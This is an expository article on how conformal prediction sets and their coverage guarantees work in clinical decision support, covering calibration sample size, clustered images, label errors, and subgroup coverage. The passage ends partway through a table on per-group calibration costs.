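# Over-reliance on statistical coverage guarantees in clinical decision support

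## Prediction sets, coverage and how they are calculated

Clinical decision support is software that combines information about a patient with medical knowledge, or with data on earlier patients, to give the clinician an assessment or recommendation. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computerised systems back to the 1970s. Many systems use rules that experts wrote, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Others use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from past records or images and applies them to the next patient. Diagnostic software has traditionally returned a list of possible diagnoses, and this approach is still current. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains which decision support programs count as medical devices,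 describes a program that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a differential diagnosis, the doctor's working list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness.

For each patient, some newer tools return a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses (or a range of values for a measurement) instead of a single answer. The developer also states the coverage, which is the share of patients whose set contains the true answer. The target coverage, such as 90%, is called the nominal coverage and is written 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of misses (0.1 in this case). The methods are called conformal prediction. They are attractive because a theorem guarantees that, under one assumption about the patients, average coverage will be at least the nominal figure, however bad the underlying model is.

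Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* that the approach could overcome the safety limitations of current methods. The theorem behind conformal prediction is sound, but it only guarantees coverage on average, and their conclusion goes well beyond that. Judging what a doctor, hospital or regulator can infer from "90% coverage" requires knowing how prediction sets are calculated.

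### What a single answer and a raw score leave out

Most medical AI systems return one answer per patient. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) object in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* that such an answer usually comes without any assessment of its reliability. A network trained on one laboratory's slides will also grade slides from another laboratory, or a rare kind of tissue absent from its training data, without indicating that these grades may be less reliable.

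Adding the model's score to the prediction set does not necessarily show how likely each diagnosis is. A typical neural network produces one number per diagnosis, and a function called softmax rescales those numbers so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the rescaling does not make them match how often the diagnoses are correct. Diagnoses with a softmax score of 0.7 may be right half the time.

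When a model's probabilities are calibrated, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out as predicted. Calibrated probabilities let a doctor weigh each possible error by the harm it could do. Hullman and colleagues imagine a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online. If the model assigns a moderate probability to a rare but deadly condition, the doctor may send the patient straight to a specialist, even though a harmless condition is more likely. Developers can use extra labelled data to bring raw scores closer to calibration, but the amount needed becomes impractical when there are many possible diagnoses and the probabilities must be right within every subgroup of patients.

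A calibrated probability applies to one candidate diagnosis, whereas coverage describes how often, over many patients, a procedure produces sets that include the correct diagnosis. The set alone does not show which of its members is most likely. Neither calibration nor coverage is enough to make a tool useful. If 6% of patients in an emergency department have pneumonia, a program that gave every patient a 6% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help clinicians distinguish those who have it from those who do not. Similarly, a program that listed every possible diagnosis for every patient would have 100% coverage but would not rule anything out.

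In practice, prediction sets can reach their target coverage even when the underlying model's probabilities are relatively poorly calibrated. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, predicted coronary artery disease with a random forest and with plain logistic regression. The forest's probabilities differed more from observed frequencies, by an average of 0.140 against 0.097. Yet prediction sets built on the forest, by majority vote over 15 random splits of the data, contained the true answer for 96.7% of the test patients, against a target of 90%. There were only 60 test patients, too few to conclude much from the excess over 90%.

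### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the mathematics of conformal prediction in a 2005 book. The version that most people use is split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the labelled patients into separate groups. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that, for diagnosis, comes to this:

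1. Train a model on one group of patients, then leave it alone.
2. Take a second group, the calibration set: *n* patients with known diagnoses who played no part in the training. For each of them compute a nonconformity score, a number that expresses how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's output. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th as the threshold, *q̂*. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
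4. For a new patient, compute the score of every candidate diagnosis, and put into the prediction set each one that scores no higher than *q̂*.

Calibration uses patients who were not in the training data because a model usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that scores from the training patients would be too small, so the threshold would be too low and the prediction sets would miss the true answer more often than the guarantee allows. A variant called full conformal prediction does not set patients aside, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate answer for every new patient, which is impractical for a large neural network.

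Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage. The position of the threshold is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so *q̂* is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, say 0.82. Since the score is 1 minus the probability, the set includes every diagnosis with a model probability of at least 0.18. For a patient who arrives out of breath, the model produces the following output:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
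|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |

The prediction set is {pneumonia, heart failure}. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, is excluded because its score of 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.82. The model still gave it a probability of 15%, which many doctors would consider high enough to order a scan. The threshold is 0.82 because 90 of the 99 calibration patients had a true diagnosis with a probability of 0.18 or more, and the procedure leaves out the true diagnoses of the other nine. If the breathless patient does have an embolism, this is one of the misses that a 90% target allows.

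The developer could instead have used the score from adaptive prediction sets, which ranks the diagnoses from most to least likely and adds up the probabilities up to and including the candidate. The scores for this patient would then be 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00. The calibration patients' scores would change too, so the 0.82 would no longer apply and the set might be different. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score yields the smallest sets on average, but its coverage tends to fall short of the target on hard cases and exceed it on easy ones. The adaptive score is an attempt to even this out.

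When a model predicts a number, the usual score is the size of its error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 calibration patients is six days, a predicted hospital stay of ten days becomes a range from four to sixteen days. This score gives every patient a range of the same width, including those whose outcomes are much harder to predict. A common refinement divides each error by an estimate of how much outcomes vary among similar patients, so that the range is wider for less predictable patients.

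### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short enough to give in full, and the example will carry it.

The breathless patient's true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, has a score *s*. A diagnosis enters the set exactly when its score is at most *q̂*, so the set covers the true diagnosis exactly when *s* ≤ *q̂*.

Put *s* together with the 99 calibration scores and sort all 100, assuming for simplicity that no two are equal. If the new patient is of a kind with the calibration patients, *s* is as likely to come 1st as 37th or 100th. Every rank has a probability of 1/100. And *s* is at most the 90th smallest calibration score precisely when its rank among the 100 is 90 or lower, because in that case no more than 89 calibration scores lie below it. The probability of that is 90/100. For any *n* and any α that is not too small for the sample, the same reasoning gives

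P(the set contains the true answer) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This is also why the recipe uses *n* + 1, which counts the new patient along with the *n* calibration patients. Rounding up never lowers coverage and raises it by at most 1/(*n* + 1), so with 99 calibration patients the true coverage is between the target and one percentage point above it. Ties between scores can raise it further. If the calibration set is so small that the required position exceeds *n*, as with eight patients and a 90% target, the threshold becomes infinite and the tool lists every possible answer.

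The coverage guarantee holds even when the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to the true diagnoses of the calibration patients, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of answers, just large enough to reach the coverage target, and are not useful.

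The argument does depend on the new patient being "of a kind with" the calibration patients, an assumption formally called exchangeability. The records *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ₊₁ of the calibration patients and the new patient, each with its true diagnosis, are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. A statistician who received the 100 records in shuffled order, and knew how they had come about, would then have no grounds for picking out one of them as the new patient's. Drawing all 100 patients at random from one hospital's register satisfies the assumption, but calibrating on summer patients and using the tool during a winter flu epidemic probably does not.

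Exchangeability is weaker than the usual textbook assumption that cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Exchangeable cases need not be independent, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note that they are identically distributed. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) is therefore imprecise at best when it describes exchangeability as permitting certain forms of distribution shift, meaning differences between the calibration patients and the patients on whom the tool is used. A patient from a different population breaks the assumption, and the proof then fails at the claim that every rank is equally likely. If the new patients' true diagnoses tend to score higher than those of the calibration patients, *s* will land among the top ten ranks more than a tenth of the time, and coverage will fall below 90%.

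When the assumption does hold, experimental results agree with the theorem. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five networks on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion and five more on tissue slides with and without tumour. They calibrated with 500 skin images and 1,000 slide images, repeated each calibration ten times with new random samples, and found that coverage on further images from the same source met its target. They criticise the method on other grounds.

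### The case for the method in medicine

Hospitals often buy AI as a closed product. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, observe that manufacturers of regulated devices are unlikely to let anyone retrain or modify a commercial model, which rules out many ways of estimating uncertainty. Conformal prediction needs only the model's output scores and some labelled patient data, so a hospital or researcher can apply it without the manufacturer's help to any model that reveals its scores.

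The other main advantage of conformal prediction is that its guarantee is proven. Mehrtens and colleagues describe rival methods of estimating a network's uncertainty as heuristics with no guarantee. The conformal guarantee requires no knowledge of how patients' data are distributed, and it holds for a finite number of calibration patients, whereas many statistical guarantees are only approximations that improve as the sample grows. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) notes that people often promote conformal prediction for this reason, and recommends it where the calibration set is large enough.

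Prediction sets also resemble how doctors already work. Lu, Lemay and colleagues contrast a single answer, "basal cell carcinoma, 0.51", with a set that also lists squamous cell carcinoma at 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis at 0.13. The set looks like a differential diagnosis, and its length is a rough indication of uncertainty. The same researchers interviewed four clinicians about how software should present its predictions. One radiologist told them, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%," and went on to ask for plain categories such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". These comments argue against raw scores but only weakly support prediction sets, and four interviews in one hospital system are too few to settle the question.

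Better evidence comes from counting the errors that a set can catch. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer analysis, the single best answer was often wrong, but the prediction set still contained the right one in 79.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 72.6% for breast cancer subtype to 87.3% for the site of a lung cancer biopsy. This is a real gain for patients whose correct diagnosis would otherwise not have been shown, but its size depends on how long the sets were, because a list of every possible answer would catch every error. One of the study's examples is a set of three breast cancer subtypes, which still leaves most of the diagnostic work to the doctor. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that the sets reliably contained the true class of abnormal cervical cells but often included unlikely classes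 too.

Researchers have tried the method on several kinds of clinical problem.

- In imaging, Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, graded the narrowing of the spinal canal on scans of 409 patients and reached 90.1% coverage with an average of 1.28 grades per set, on a four-grade scale.
- In pathology, Olsson and colleagues set a target of 99.9% for detecting cancer in 794 prostate biopsies; one prediction was wrong, against 14 for the same AI without conformal prediction, and the price was that 22% of the biopsies went to a human for review.
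- In risk prediction, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe a sepsis alarm in two emergency departments that uses conformal prediction to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of sounding.

The sepsis alarm has been in live use, and deaths from sepsis were 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' model of earlier trends predicted. But the study compared periods before and after the alarm's introduction, without randomising patients, and it evaluated the alarm as a whole. Nurses received an alert, not a list of diagnoses with a coverage figure. The study therefore provides some evidence that a tool with a conformal component can help patients, but hardly any about what happens when a doctor reads a prediction set.

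### What the 90% refers to

The probability in the theorem is an average over both the new patients who might arrive and the calibration patients the hospital might have collected. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. If a hospital has calibrated its tool properly, on patients exchangeable with those it will treat, it can infer that the procedure produces sets containing the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time in this averaged sense. A tool working as designed can therefore leave the true diagnosis off the list for about one patient in ten.

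A 90% coverage guarantee does not mean that a particular patient has a 90% chance of having one of the listed conditions. No method can guarantee that for each patient without further assumptions about the data. Even *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), an exposition of conformal prediction, makes this mistake when it explains a set {B, D} at the 95% level by saying that the disease is B or D with 95% probability.

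The example of the breathless patient shows the difference. Suppose the model's three probabilities are calibrated. Then 55% of patients with exactly this output have pneumonia and 30% have heart failure, so the set {pneumonia, heart failure} contains the correct diagnosis for 85% of them. Sets for patients with clearer symptoms are right more often, which brings the average to 90%. The 15% whom the set fails all have the third disease, the one that can kill within hours, but the coverage figure does not account for the severity of a missed disease.

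## How the size and quality of the calibration sample limit the guarantee

Marginal coverage is partly an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital computes its threshold *q̂* from only one set and applies it to every later patient, perhaps for years. If that set happens to contain too many easy cases, the threshold will be too low, and coverage for the hospital's patients will be below the guaranteed level. The theorem still holds because other calibration sets would have erred in the opposite direction.

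Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues focus on this limit in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, released in December 2025 and published in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2026. They accept that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but point out that a hospital would see average coverage settle at 90% only if it collected many calibration sets, used each on many patients, and averaged the results. In effect, it would have to recalibrate with fresh patients before each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. A developer who takes "any size" at face value may calibrate on a handful of patients and end up with coverage far below the stated rate.

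If 500 hospitals each calibrated the same tool once on their own patients, average coverage across the hospitals would be about 90%. But misses would be more common at hospitals with unlucky calibration samples, and every patient there would face that higher risk.

### How far a single calibration can stray

For independent patients and scores without ties, there is an exact formula for the luck of the draw. Replace each calibration score by its percentile, meaning the share of all patients whose true diagnosis has a lower score. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* scores, with *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and its percentile is the hospital's true coverage, the share of future patients whose sets will contain the right diagnosis. The *k*-th smallest of *n* evenly spread random numbers follows a known distribution,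 so

true coverage ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*).

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk. With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, *k* is ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. True coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores lie below the 85th percentile, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For larger samples, coverage is below 85% when at least *k* of the *n* scores lie below the 85th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. The results for a 90% target are as follows.

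| Calibration patients | Position of the threshold | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | One calibration in 20 has true coverage below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | 20% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46th | 11% | 82.6% |
| 99 | 90th | 6% | 84.7% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 901st | about one in a million | 88.4% |

The row for 99 patients describes the hospital with the breathless patient. Its average coverage is exactly 90%, but there is a 6% chance that its calibration set leaves true coverage below 85%.

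Kladny and colleagues tested the theory on a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, then repeatedly calibrated it on small separate sets and measured the coverage each calibration produced. With sets of ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With sets of 200, the shortfall disappeared. Average coverage was above 90% at every set size, as the theorem requires, so reporting only the average would have hidden the shortfall.

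The risk falls slowly between those sizes. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that, with 30 calibration patients, coverage has a 15% chance of being below 85% and a 4% chance of being below 80%.

A larger calibration sample makes any shortfall in coverage smaller, but not less likely. The chance that true coverage is below 90% is 35% with ten patients, 47% with 200 and 48% with 1,000. The chance is lowest with ten patients because rounding up the position of the threshold matters most in a small sample. A hospital that calibrates on 1,000 patients therefore has about an even chance of falling below its target, but would expect the shortfall to be only a percentage point or so.

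Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the probability of coverage in that range as about 96%. The spread shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so extra precision requires many more cases. By the same formula, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that coverage is at least 88% needs about 650 patients, and one who wants at least 89% needs about 2,500.

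Published medical studies often use fewer than 1,000 calibration cases. The skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* calibrated on roughly 500 images. If those images were independent and the target coverage were 90%, one calibration in 20 would have true coverage below about 87.7%. That shortfall is tolerable for many purposes, but it can be much larger with samples of a few dozen, which arise easily when a disease is rare or when a developer computes a separate threshold for each group of patients.

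### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A developer can also state the guarantee in a form that takes the luck of the draw into account. Instead of one probability it has two: with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the resulting threshold will have true coverage of at least some stated level. Kladny and colleagues give Vovk's version. For any margin ε, the standard recipe has true coverage of at least 1 − α − ε with confidence 1 − δ, where

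δ = P(Binomial(*n*, α + ε) ≤ ⌊α(*n* + 1) − 1⌋).

The brackets mean "round down". With 50 patients, a 90% target and a margin of five points, δ is the chance of four or fewer misses in 50 trials that each have a 15% chance of a miss. This is 11%, as in the table. The developer can promise coverage of at least 85% with 89% confidence. That is less impressive than "90% guaranteed", but it describes the tool the hospital will use.

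Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, runs the calculation in reverse, starting from the coverage and confidence the user wants and finding the least strict threshold that delivers both. Suppose the 99-patient hospital wants to be 95% confident that its true coverage is at least 90%. The hospital then has to set its threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If this raises the threshold from 0.82 to 0.87, pulmonary embolism, which scores 0.85, enters the breathless patient's set. The set then contains all three diseases, so it rules none out.

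The smaller the calibration sample, the longer the sets must be to provide this extra confidence. To be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%, a hospital with 50 calibration patients must use the 49th smallest score as its threshold, which raises average coverage to 96% and lengthens the sets. With 200 patients, it uses the 188th smallest score, and average coverage is 93.5%. With 1,000, it uses the 916th, and average coverage is 91.5%. With fewer than 29 patients, even the largest score is too low to give 95% confidence, so the tool has to list every diagnosis for every patient.

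Two related methods, risk-controlling prediction sets and learn-then-test, give the same kind of guarantee for a wider range of errors, such as the share of a tumour that an outline misses. Both test candidate thresholds on the calibration data and keep only those that, with high confidence, have an acceptable error rate. Kladny and colleagues say their criticism does not generally apply to these methods. But with δ at 5%, up to one calibration in 20 will still produce a threshold with an unacceptable error rate, and no one can tell which from the calibration data.

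Small samples cause the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers may want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft but have few simulations for some regions. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) also replace the average guarantee with a probability statement about the single predictor in use, and show that the two guarantees converge as the calibration set grows.

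A calibration set of 200 independent patients supports a claim of at least 86% coverage with 95% confidence, and many hospitals could label that many for a common condition. Kladny and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude that guarantees of this kind become useful only with very large calibration sets. Their objection is much stronger for rare diseases, and against developers who quote the theorem without giving the size of the calibration set.

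### Many images from few patients

All of these figures assume that the calibration cases are independent, and in medical imaging they often are not. A pathologist's slide can yield hundreds of small image patches, and a blood smear hundreds of cells. Images from one slide come from the same patient and share staining and lighting. If the model does poorly on one, it will probably do poorly on the others too.

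Ramos and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every image from the same source has an identical score. With 1,000 patches, 100 from each of ten slides, the calibration procedure picks the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the highest-scoring slide. True coverage then has the same distribution as it would with only ten patients, and the chance that it falls below 85% is 20%, compared with one in a million for 1,000 independent patches. Adding more patches from the same slides would not change this.

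In practice, images from the same slide are only partly alike. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the average number per slide, and ρ measures how similar images from the same slide are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). For 3,600 cell images from 30 slides, *m* is 120. A modest ρ of 0.1 reduces the 3,600 images to the equivalent of about 280 independent ones, and a ρ of 0.5 reduces them to about 60. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for a conformal threshold.

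*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on for a portable microscope that looks for malaria in blood cells. Its calibration sample has almost exactly this shape, with about 3,600 cells from about 30 slides. The researchers used it to certify an upper limit on the detector's error rate when images are noisy or blurred and software has tried to restore them. Treating the cells as independent, they obtained a limit of 5.4%, which was supposed to hold in 95% of trials. They then divided the slides anew 200 times, keeping all cells from a slide on the same side of the division, and the limit held in only 40 trials (20%). When they counted each slide as one observation, the limit rose to 25.2% and held in all 200.

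The two limits would have led to different decisions about restoration. Without it, the detector was wrong on 23.9% of degraded images, so a limit of 5.4% seems to prove that restoration helps. The slide-level limit, which averaged 26.6% over three training runs, is too high to prove this. Restoration may well work, since the measured error was far lower after it, but 30 slides were too few to certify the improvement by this method. He and colleagues estimate that 38 independent slides would have been enough under their assumptions.

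The 20% figure applies to a limit on the error rate, not to conformal coverage. He and colleagues also tested a conformal threshold, designed to accept 95% of ordinary malaria cells and refer the rest to an expert. Clustering did less damage to this threshold. Average coverage was 95.0%, and coverage fell below the target in 98 of the 200 trials, about what any correctly calibrated threshold would show. However, coverage varied more than it should have. The middle 95% of the trials ranged from 93.2% to 96.5%, whereas the Beta formula for 3,600 independent cells gives about 94.3% to 95.7%. Part of the extra spread must come from the limited number of test cells.

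This result comes from one dataset, and all 200 trials reused the same small pool of slides. He and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis on breast tissue but discarded the result because they could not reconcile their records of the number of patients. The underlying statistics are not in doubt, though, and apply equally to several scans of one patient or neighbouring slices of one scan. A buyer who reads that a developer calibrated a tool on 5,000 images still needs to know how many patients the images came from.

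### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong or disputed

Calibration compares the model's output with the diagnosis in the record, so the guarantee covers the recorded diagnosis, which may differ from the patient's actual disease. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that coverage of recorded diagnoses does not automatically carry over to the true ones, but that it does if the true diagnoses tend to fit the model's output at least as well as the recorded ones.

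Random clerical errors usually satisfy this condition. Suppose that 20% of the calibration labels are wrong at random and fit the model's output worse than any correct label. To include 90% of the recorded labels, the threshold has to admit all of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. Coverage of the true diagnosis is then close to 100%, but the sets are longer than necessary. Some methods remove this excess by adjusting the threshold for the level of label noise. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tests several of them on medical images and ordinary photographs. A hospital would have to estimate that level by checking some of its records against a better source.

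Systematic labeling errors are more dangerous than random ones. If doctors at a hospital tend to record pulmonary embolism as pneumonia, and the model learned from the same records, its output will closely match the wrong labels. The calibration scores and the threshold will then be low, and the tool will report excellent coverage while leaving out the embolisms.

Disagreement among experts has a similar effect. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured it in dermatology in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, using photographs of 1,949 cases and a list of 419 skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses. The usual practice is to reduce such rankings to a single winning diagnosis and calibrate on that. Stutz and colleagues instead kept all the opinions. They gave a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second choice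 a half, and so on, then scaled each case's weights to total 100%. If one dermatologist lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, psoriasis has 60% of the weight and eczema 40%. A prediction set containing only psoriasis then covers the winning diagnosis but only 60% of expert opinion.

They set the target at 73%, to match how often the classifier's top three answers included the winning diagnosis. After ordinary calibration, the sets reached that target for the winning diagnosis but covered on average only about 62% of the weight of expert opinion. Some of the missing conditions were serious. In one of their examples, experts had listed melanoma and the set left it out. Voting shifts the threshold in the opposite direction from random errors. It replaces a range of expert opinion with the most typical diagnosis, which tends to fit the model better than the alternatives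 do, so the threshold comes out too low.

To fix this, they include the experts' disagreement in the calibration data. For each calibration case they draw ten labels at random in proportion to the weights, so the psoriasis case above would appear about six times as psoriasis and four times as eczema. This closed the gap, and average coverage of expert opinion reached 73%. The average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

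Drawing ten labels per case also weakens the guarantee, because ten copies of one case are not exchangeable with a single new patient. The proven coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% for a 90% target, although coverage stayed near the target in the experiments. Drawing a single label per case keeps the full guarantee but makes coverage depend more on which labels happen to be drawn. Another variant recovers nearly the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data for a further correction.

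Stutz and colleagues point out that establishing a patient's actual condition usually takes invasive and expensive tests. Their method therefore covers what dermatologists would say about a photograph, not the condition itself, and all of the dermatologists may be wrong. A developer could instead calibrate only on patients whose diagnosis a biopsy has confirmed, but doctors choose whom to biopsy, mostly because something looks suspicious, so those patients would not resemble the people on whom the tool will be used.

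## Patient groups and diseases that an average coverage figure can hide

A large calibration set with accurate diagnoses makes average coverage predictable, but it does not control which patients the tool misses. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients have a particular disease and the tool never lists it for any of them. For everyone else, the list includes the true diagnosis 97% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0, or just over 95%. The hospital can truthfully report that the tool meets a 95% target, even though it misses every patient with the disease.

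The rarer a disease is, the lower coverage can be among patients who have it, even when overall coverage is high. If overall coverage is *C* and a share μ of patients have the disease, coverage among those patients can be as low as 1 − (1 − *C*)/μ, or zero where this is negative. With 90% coverage overall, coverage must be at least 50% for a disease that affects 20% of patients, but it can be zero for one that affects 10% or fewer. Many conditions doctors most want to catch affect fewer than 10% of patients.

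Class-conditional coverage is coverage among patients who truly have a given diagnosis, and group-conditional coverage is coverage within a group, such as patients of one sex or at one hospital. The standard theorem guarantees neither. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, overall coverage is 90.5%, which meets a 90% target. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a tool with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women.

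Mehrtens and colleagues also measured the problem in their skin-lesion experiment on the HAM10K dataset. Overall coverage met its target, but it was above the target only for common moles and below it for all six other classes, including melanoma, the most dangerous. A likely reason is that all seven classes share one threshold. Moles are common, so they supply many of the calibration scores, and a network that has seen many moles tends to recognise them easily. Their low scores lower the threshold so much that it is too strict for the other classes. Using the adaptive score did not prevent this.

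Coverage differs between diseases, so the overall figure also depends on how common each disease is among the patients. The guarantee does not extend to any other subset of patients either, such as those whose prediction set contains only one diagnosis.

An average coverage guarantee limits how many patients can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of patients have individual coverage (coverage among patients with exactly the same recorded features) of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least half of patients must have individual coverage of 80% or more, and at least four-fifths must have 50% or more. But the bound reaches zero at δ = 0.1, so a tenth of patients could have zero coverage.

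### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like themselves. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

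Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data. If a method guaranteed 90% coverage for essentially every possible patient, whatever the population, it would have to produce very large sets of diagnoses. For any patient whose exact combination of features has no chance of recurring, each possible diagnosis would need at least a 90% chance of appearing in the set. With the 419 skin conditions in the study by Stutz and colleagues, the average set would contain at least 377 of them. If the tool predicted a number instead, its range would be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

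A tool that guarantees 90% coverage for every kind of patient has to list nearly every disease, because no finite sample can rule out an exception for one particular kind of patient. A woman's age, pulse and laboratory values may be measured so precisely that no calibration patient matches her exactly, and some narrow range around her values will also contain no calibration patient. Two populations could be identical outside that range but differ within it, where patients in the first have the usual mix of diseases and patients in the second all have a pulmonary embolism. If the range is narrow enough, calibration samples from the two populations will almost always look the same, so the tool will return the same lists for both. To keep its guarantee in the second population, the tool must list embolism for patients in this range at least 90% of the time, so it must do the same in the first.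 The same argument applies to every other disease.

Doctors avoid this problem by assuming that patients with nearly the same test results tend to have the same diseases. Statisticians can make a similar assumption, and coverage for individuals can then approach its target as the data grow, but the guarantee loses its main attraction, which was being free of assumptions. Tools with very coarse inputs can also avoid the problem. If a tool uses only sex and age band, many calibration patients will match the new patient exactly, and the developer can calibrate on those alone.

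Barber and colleagues asked whether a more modest guarantee would be feasible, one that covers every group above a certain size without naming the groups in advance. One way to achieve this is to raise the overall target. A tool with 99.5% coverage overall has at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. But the sets of diagnoses become very long, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. The hospital with 99 calibration patients would need 99% coverage overall to guarantee 90% in every group of at least a tenth of patients, so its threshold would have to be the largest of the 99 scores. For groups of a twentieth, even the largest score would be too low, and the tool would have to list every diagnosis for every patient.

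### A separate threshold for each group or diagnosis

A coverage guarantee for each group becomes practical when the developer names a limited number of groups beforehand. The simplest method, Mondrian calibration, divides the calibration patients into non-overlapping categories and computes a threshold for each one. Vovk shows that the usual guarantee then holds within every category, as long as the patients are exchangeable. The categories can be groups of patients, such as men and women, or diagnoses.

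The tool can use diagnoses as categories even though nobody yet knows the new patient's diagnosis, because it compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis. In the example of the breathless patient, pulmonary embolism was left out because its score of 0.85 was above the common threshold of 0.82. Suppose the calibration patients who had an embolism produce a threshold of 0.93, because the model usually gives embolisms a low probability. Embolism would then be included. On average, at least 90% of patients with an embolism will have it on their list, but so will many patients without one.

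Each threshold needs its own calibration patients, and its true coverage depends partly on which patients happen to be sampled. With a 90% target and 200 calibration patients, each threshold has a 1.5% chance of true coverage below 85%. Requiring 200 patients for every combination of a few ordinary attributes gives the following totals.

| Categories | Thresholds | Calibration patients |
|---|---|---|
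| Two sexes | 2 | 400 |
| Two sexes, six skin types | 12 | 2,400 |
| Two sexes, six skin types, four age bands | 48 | 9,600 |
| The same, with seven diagnoses | 336 | 67,200 |

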